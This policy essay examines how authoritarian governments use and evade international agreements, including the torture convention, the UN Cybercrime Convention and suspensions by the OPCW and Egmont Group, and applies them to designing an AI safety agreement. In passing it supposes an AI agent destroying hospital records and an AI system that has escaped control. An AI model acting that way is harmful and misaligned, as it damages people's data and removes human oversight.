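Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* compares how often dictatorships joined the UN Convention Against Torture between 1985 and 1996. On one of its two torture scales, no dictatorship without reported torture ratified the convention. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4% a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8%. Among democracies, those without torture joined most readily.

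Vreeland attributes this to dictatorships that allow opposition parties. Where a single party or general rules by fear, few people dare to resist, so the regime needs less torture. More people challenge the regime when opposition parties are legal, and the police torture more of them. The parties also have some influence, and joining the convention is an easy concession to them. Augusto Pinochet legalised parties in Chile in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next.

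Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, object that this doesn't explain why opponents would demand the convention if it doesn't restrain dictators. They propose that a torturer who signs risks prosecution abroad if he loses power. By signing and continuing to torture, he shows his opponents that he intends never to lose power, and some of them give up.

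Hollyer and Rosendorff tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes over the same period, counting each leader's time in office as a regime. Their model estimates a leader's risk of losing power at any moment, given that he has lasted until then. After they allowed for torture levels, political parties, wealth and other factors, the coefficient for signing was about −0.66 to −0.71. Since e^(−0.66) ≈ 0.52, signatories faced roughly half the risk of similar non-signatories. When they left out leaders who had inherited a predecessor's signature, signatories' risk fell to a little over a third of that of non-signatories.

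Hollyer and Rosendorff warn that these results don't prove that signing keeps dictators in power. Determined leaders may both sign more often and last longer, as the theory also predicts. When ratification replaces signature in the analysis, the estimate stays similar but is no longer statistically significant. This fits poorly with a theory about legal risk, because a signature alone doesn't bind a state. The data also end two years before British police arrested Pinochet in London, so it is uncertain how many dictators of the time took foreign prosecution seriously. *Divergent Incentives for Dictators*, a later article, adds that the two institutions that might restrain a dictator can have opposing effects. Its abstract suggests that opposition parties encourage him to sign, while effective courts make him consider the consequences of breaking the promise.

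Ginsburg (2020), in *Authoritarian International Law?*, looks beyond human rights and argues that authoritarian leaders fear losing their freedom or their lives if they lose office, so they favour agreements that help them control opponents at home. They avoid public commitments and international courts because these might embarrass them. He expects them to prefer looser treaties and direct negotiation, and fears they will increasingly use international law to repress one another's critics.

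Ginsburg's data cover more than 9,000 bilateral treaties from 1949 to 2017. Pairs of democracies made most of them, although such pairs were a minority of possible pairs until after 1990. An authoritarian state was more than ten times as likely to make a treaty with a democracy as with another authoritarian state. Non-democracies brought only three of the first 25 contentious cases at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Ginsburg also read the founding documents of 94 international organisations. Those with mostly authoritarian members mentioned human rights and democracy as often as the others did. However, the most authoritarian group mentioned them less often and was less likely to set up a court.

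The treaty figures probably understate how much authoritarian governments cooperate, since they include only treaties registered with the UN, and China registered none until 1985. They also omit secret arrangements between security services, which matter most to exiles. Hurd (2020), in *Legal Games*, points out that democracies also use law to pursue their own goals. Another reply, *Limits of Authoritarian International Law*, contends that ordinary international law shares many of the concepts that Ginsburg treats as authoritarian, such as opposition to terrorism and separatism. Ginsburg accepts that much of what authoritarian states do with international law isn't authoritarian in character.

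An AI agreement differs from the torture convention because it offers governments something they want. An AI agent that destroys hospital records is a problem for a dictator too, so he may report accidents honestly while misusing the files he gets in return. Other members could infer little about his reporting or his misuse from his signature, but they might infer more from which optional clauses he accepts. Under the torture convention, a committee can hear complaints only against states that separately agree to it, and Vreeland notes that far fewer dictatorships accept this procedure than join the convention. A layered agreement could require any government that wanted sensitive data to accept audits and a complaints procedure. A government that refused them would still have to follow the safety rules.

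### Join the UN Cybercrime Convention, or stay out?

Democracies already face a version of this choice over the UN Cybercrime Convention. In CIVICUS's *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), Pavlina Pavlova, who coordinated campaign groups' work on the treaty, says governments that had opposed it decided to sign because it resembled treaties they already belonged to, it could improve cooperation with countries outside the Budapest Convention, and members could influence its use and any later protocols. She still considers its human-rights protections the bare minimum that Budapest members needed to ratify.

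American negotiators used a similar argument for supporting the text in 2024. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, calls that support a mistake. FDD argues that because the treaty calls for the "widest measure" of legal assistance between members, it gives bad-faith requests a respectable legal basis. An overworked justice department might grant some of them because it can't contest them all, or trade its help for a favour on something else. FDD wants the United States to promote the Budapest Convention instead and prepare its officials to refuse such requests.

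FDD also warns that Russia will cite the UN treaty against countries that never ratify it. If so, staying out protects a country less than it seems to. The United States already has legal-assistance agreements with Russia and China, so its officials would have to deal with abusive requests anyway. The stronger reason to stay out is that each democracy that joins makes more evidence available through the treaty.

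The argument for joining depends largely on votes. A contested protocol needs a two-thirds majority, so 21 states could block one if only the minimum of 60 had joined and all of them voted. The EU signatories, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom together have about 21 votes. If all 96 signatories joined and voted, opponents would need 33. But a state that signs without ratifying gets no vote, so a state that wants to shape the treaty by voting must ratify it and accept the duty to handle requests.

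Joining therefore makes most sense for a country with independent courts and enough specialists to examine suspicious requests. If a country's officials would answer requests without examining them, its joining adds one vote against a bad protocol but may endanger exiles living there. For an AI agreement, democracies would do better to secure a veto over new purposes before joining, while the other side still wants their signatures.

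### Seven responses to abuse

A complaint body can correct a person's file, as INTERPOL's does, but only if that person learns the file exists. Peer review can look for patterns of abuse. According to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, the reviews planned under that convention are meant to encourage cooperation and won't punish anyone. They would still let members raise bad conduct formally. Reviewers of an AI agreement could examine a random sample of access logs each year, including logs from democracies. Neither complaints nor peer review would stop information from flowing while members argue.

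Members can go further by cutting off an offender's access to data, removing its votes, expelling it, going to court or leaving themselves. International organisations have tried most of these measures, although usually for reasons other than misused information.

| Response | Trigger | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's membership | Failure to protect confidential financial reports | 14 months from suspension to readmission | Nigeria passed a law making the responsible office independent |
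| Chemical Weapons Convention members removed Syria's votes | Sarin and chlorine attacks | Four years from the attacks to the suspension | Little, until the government fell |
| Council of Europe expelled Russia | The full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Three weeks | People in Russia lost the protection of the European Court of Human Rights |
| Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice | Alleged financing of armed groups in eastern Ukraine | Seven years from filing to judgment | The court found that Russia had failed to investigate suspected financing, but rejected Ukraine's other claims under that treaty |
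| Burundi left the International Criminal Court | The prosecutor's inquiry into killings by the authorities | A year from notice to departure | Judges approved a full investigation two days before Burundi left |

The Egmont Group is the closest model for an AI agreement because its work depends on sensitive data. It links national financial intelligence units, the offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious payments. In July 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit because the unit had failed to protect confidential information, including reports from abroad, and depended on an anti-corruption police agency. The group readmitted the unit in September 2018, after Nigeria passed the necessary law.

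The Egmont Group also suspended Russia's unit after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Financial Action Task Force, whose rules these units help to enforce, removed Russia from leadership roles in June 2022 and suspended its membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion. Russia still had to follow the task force's standards, and it stayed in a regional body that applies them. Russia continued the war, which it could have ended only by giving up its main foreign-policy aim, whereas Nigeria wanted to be readmitted and could fix its problem with one law. Suspension is therefore more likely to work against careless handling of data than against a government that considers persecution essential to its survival.

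Syria's case was slower. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) recounts that in April 2020 the organisation's investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017. Each attack involved one bomb or cylinder, which injured between 16 and 60 or more people. In July 2020 the organisation's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria completed none of these measures.

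The full membership voted on 21 April 2021. According to SpaceWar, 87 countries supported the suspension, 15 opposed it, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the council or hold office, but it kept all its duties. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997. Russia complained at the United Nations that the vote broke a long practice of deciding by consensus. Members couldn't go further within the organisation because, as Syria Direct points out, its rules don't allow expulsion.

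The suspension didn't open Syria's weapons sites. In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the council referred in October 2025 to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, and some of the newly declared stockpile still awaited destruction, but the organisation cited a "change in circumstances", according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

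Keeping Syria in the treaty had a clear benefit, because the new government inherited the country's duties and didn't have to negotiate its way back in. But removing a government's vote doesn't protect an exile whose messages it has already received. An AI agreement would need to cut off an abusive government's access to data first, and members could debate its vote afterward.

If an AI agreement required unanimity to take away a member's votes, two governments that both spied on exiles could protect each other. Under EU law, a member can lose its votes for a serious breach of democratic values only if the other governments agree unanimously that the breach exists. The European Parliament started this process against Hungary in 2018, and *International Organizations Enablers or Impediments for Authoritarian International Law* describes how Hungary took advantage of the EU's slow procedures.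 Poland's government, which faced a similar process, promised to protect Hungary.

### The route to the International Court of Justice

A court can rule against a government even if it has enough allies to win a vote. The UN Cybercrime Convention lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The two states must first try to negotiate, and then either can request arbitration. If they can't agree how to organise the arbitration within six months, either may go to the court.

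Just Security's analysis mainly discusses using this route against Russia for sheltering hackers or refusing to help investigate them. But the clause covers any dispute about how a member interprets or applies the convention, so it should cover repurposing too. If a government obtained a journalist's emails for a fraud case and then used them to prosecute her for an article, the state that supplied them could argue that that government had broken the limit on using evidence for other cases.

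A case could go ahead only if the convention enters into force and the accused state has not opted out of the court's jurisdiction. Azerbaijan, one of the three states that have ratified, has already opted out. Russia had not done so when the analysis appeared, but still could when it ratifies. It didn't opt out of the similar clauses in the UN treaties on organised crime and corruption, and it might be reluctant to opt out of this one because it would then be unable to use the clause to sue others.

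The journalist couldn't bring the case herself. Her host government would have to base the case on its own mistake in sending the emails, and it might prefer to keep quiet. A judgment could also take years, as Ukraine found. Even so, a ruling that a use limitation means what it appears to mean would help officials in every member state refuse later requests. An AI agreement could include the same route without an opt-out, at least for members that receive sensitive data.

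### When a member leaves

Expulsion and withdrawal both end a member's duties, which can harm a safety agreement much more than the loss of one vote. A government may prefer to withdraw before the other members can penalise it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

A former member also keeps whatever it has received. An AI agreement should therefore state that its limits on using this material and passing it on still apply after a member leaves, just as the International Criminal Court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while Burundi was a member. This rule would be hard to enforce against a hostile government, so it is safer to keep sensitive files on a server and end a member's access when it leaves.

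If most members tolerate repurposing, a democracy can withdraw to avoid complicity, but it then loses its chance to block worse rules. It would usually do better to stay in and stop sending sensitive data, provided the agreement gives each sender that right.

### The cost of punishing and the cost of tolerating

The Council of Europe tried both punishment and tolerance with Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. The delegation stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution to the budget. The assembly restored the voting rights in June 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. Supporters argued that Russians would otherwise lose access to the European Court of Human Rights. Critics replied that the assembly had rewarded Russia for waiting. Less than three years later, Russia launched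 a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The compromise showed Russia that other members would give way, but it also let people in Russia keep bringing cases about new violations until September 2022. An AI agreement would face the same trade-off, and a suspended government might also stop warning others about an AI system that had escaped control.

Members can reduce that danger by deciding in advance which exchanges a penalty will never interrupt. Urgent warnings and the data needed to verify chip limits should continue in both directions, while exchanges of logs, unpatched weaknesses and test prompts stop. Russia made a similar distinction in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic-missile launches under an older agreement. Both countries had an interest in not mistaking a test for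 an attack.

The offender might still retaliate by withholding its own warnings. That threat would carry more weight from China than from Bahrain, so members would be tempted to punish small countries and excuse large ones. Such unequal treatment would be harder to arrange if each sender could stop sharing its own sensitive data without waiting for a vote, but a government that wanted a trade deal could still ignore the abuse.

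Some people would accept a good deal of abuse to keep every important country in the agreement. Scher and colleagues make a version of this argument for their treaty to halt superintelligence, because they consider superintelligence more dangerous than the treaty's monitoring powers. A simple calculation supports the argument. If admitting a repressive government lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in 100,000, the expected saving would be 10,000 lives, which could exceed the number of people the government would harm by misusing the agreement.

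However, nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and the same calculation would justify almost any abuse if the imagined disaster were large enough. It also leaves out the harm that abuse does to safety. An engineer in Shanghai may not report a hidden data centre if she believes her government will see her name.

Most of the foreseeable misuse of shared data would come from details that the safety work never needed, such as customers' names and users' prompts. Removing those details protects exiles without making a catastrophe more likely. It does not stop a government from citing the agreement to justify a repressive law or trying to widen the agreement's scope.

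Safety work sometimes requires naming a person, such as someone planning an attack with a pathogen. Members then have to weigh the risk of persecution against the risk of disaster. They can decide each request separately, based on evidence that the threat is real, without giving every member the same information in advance.
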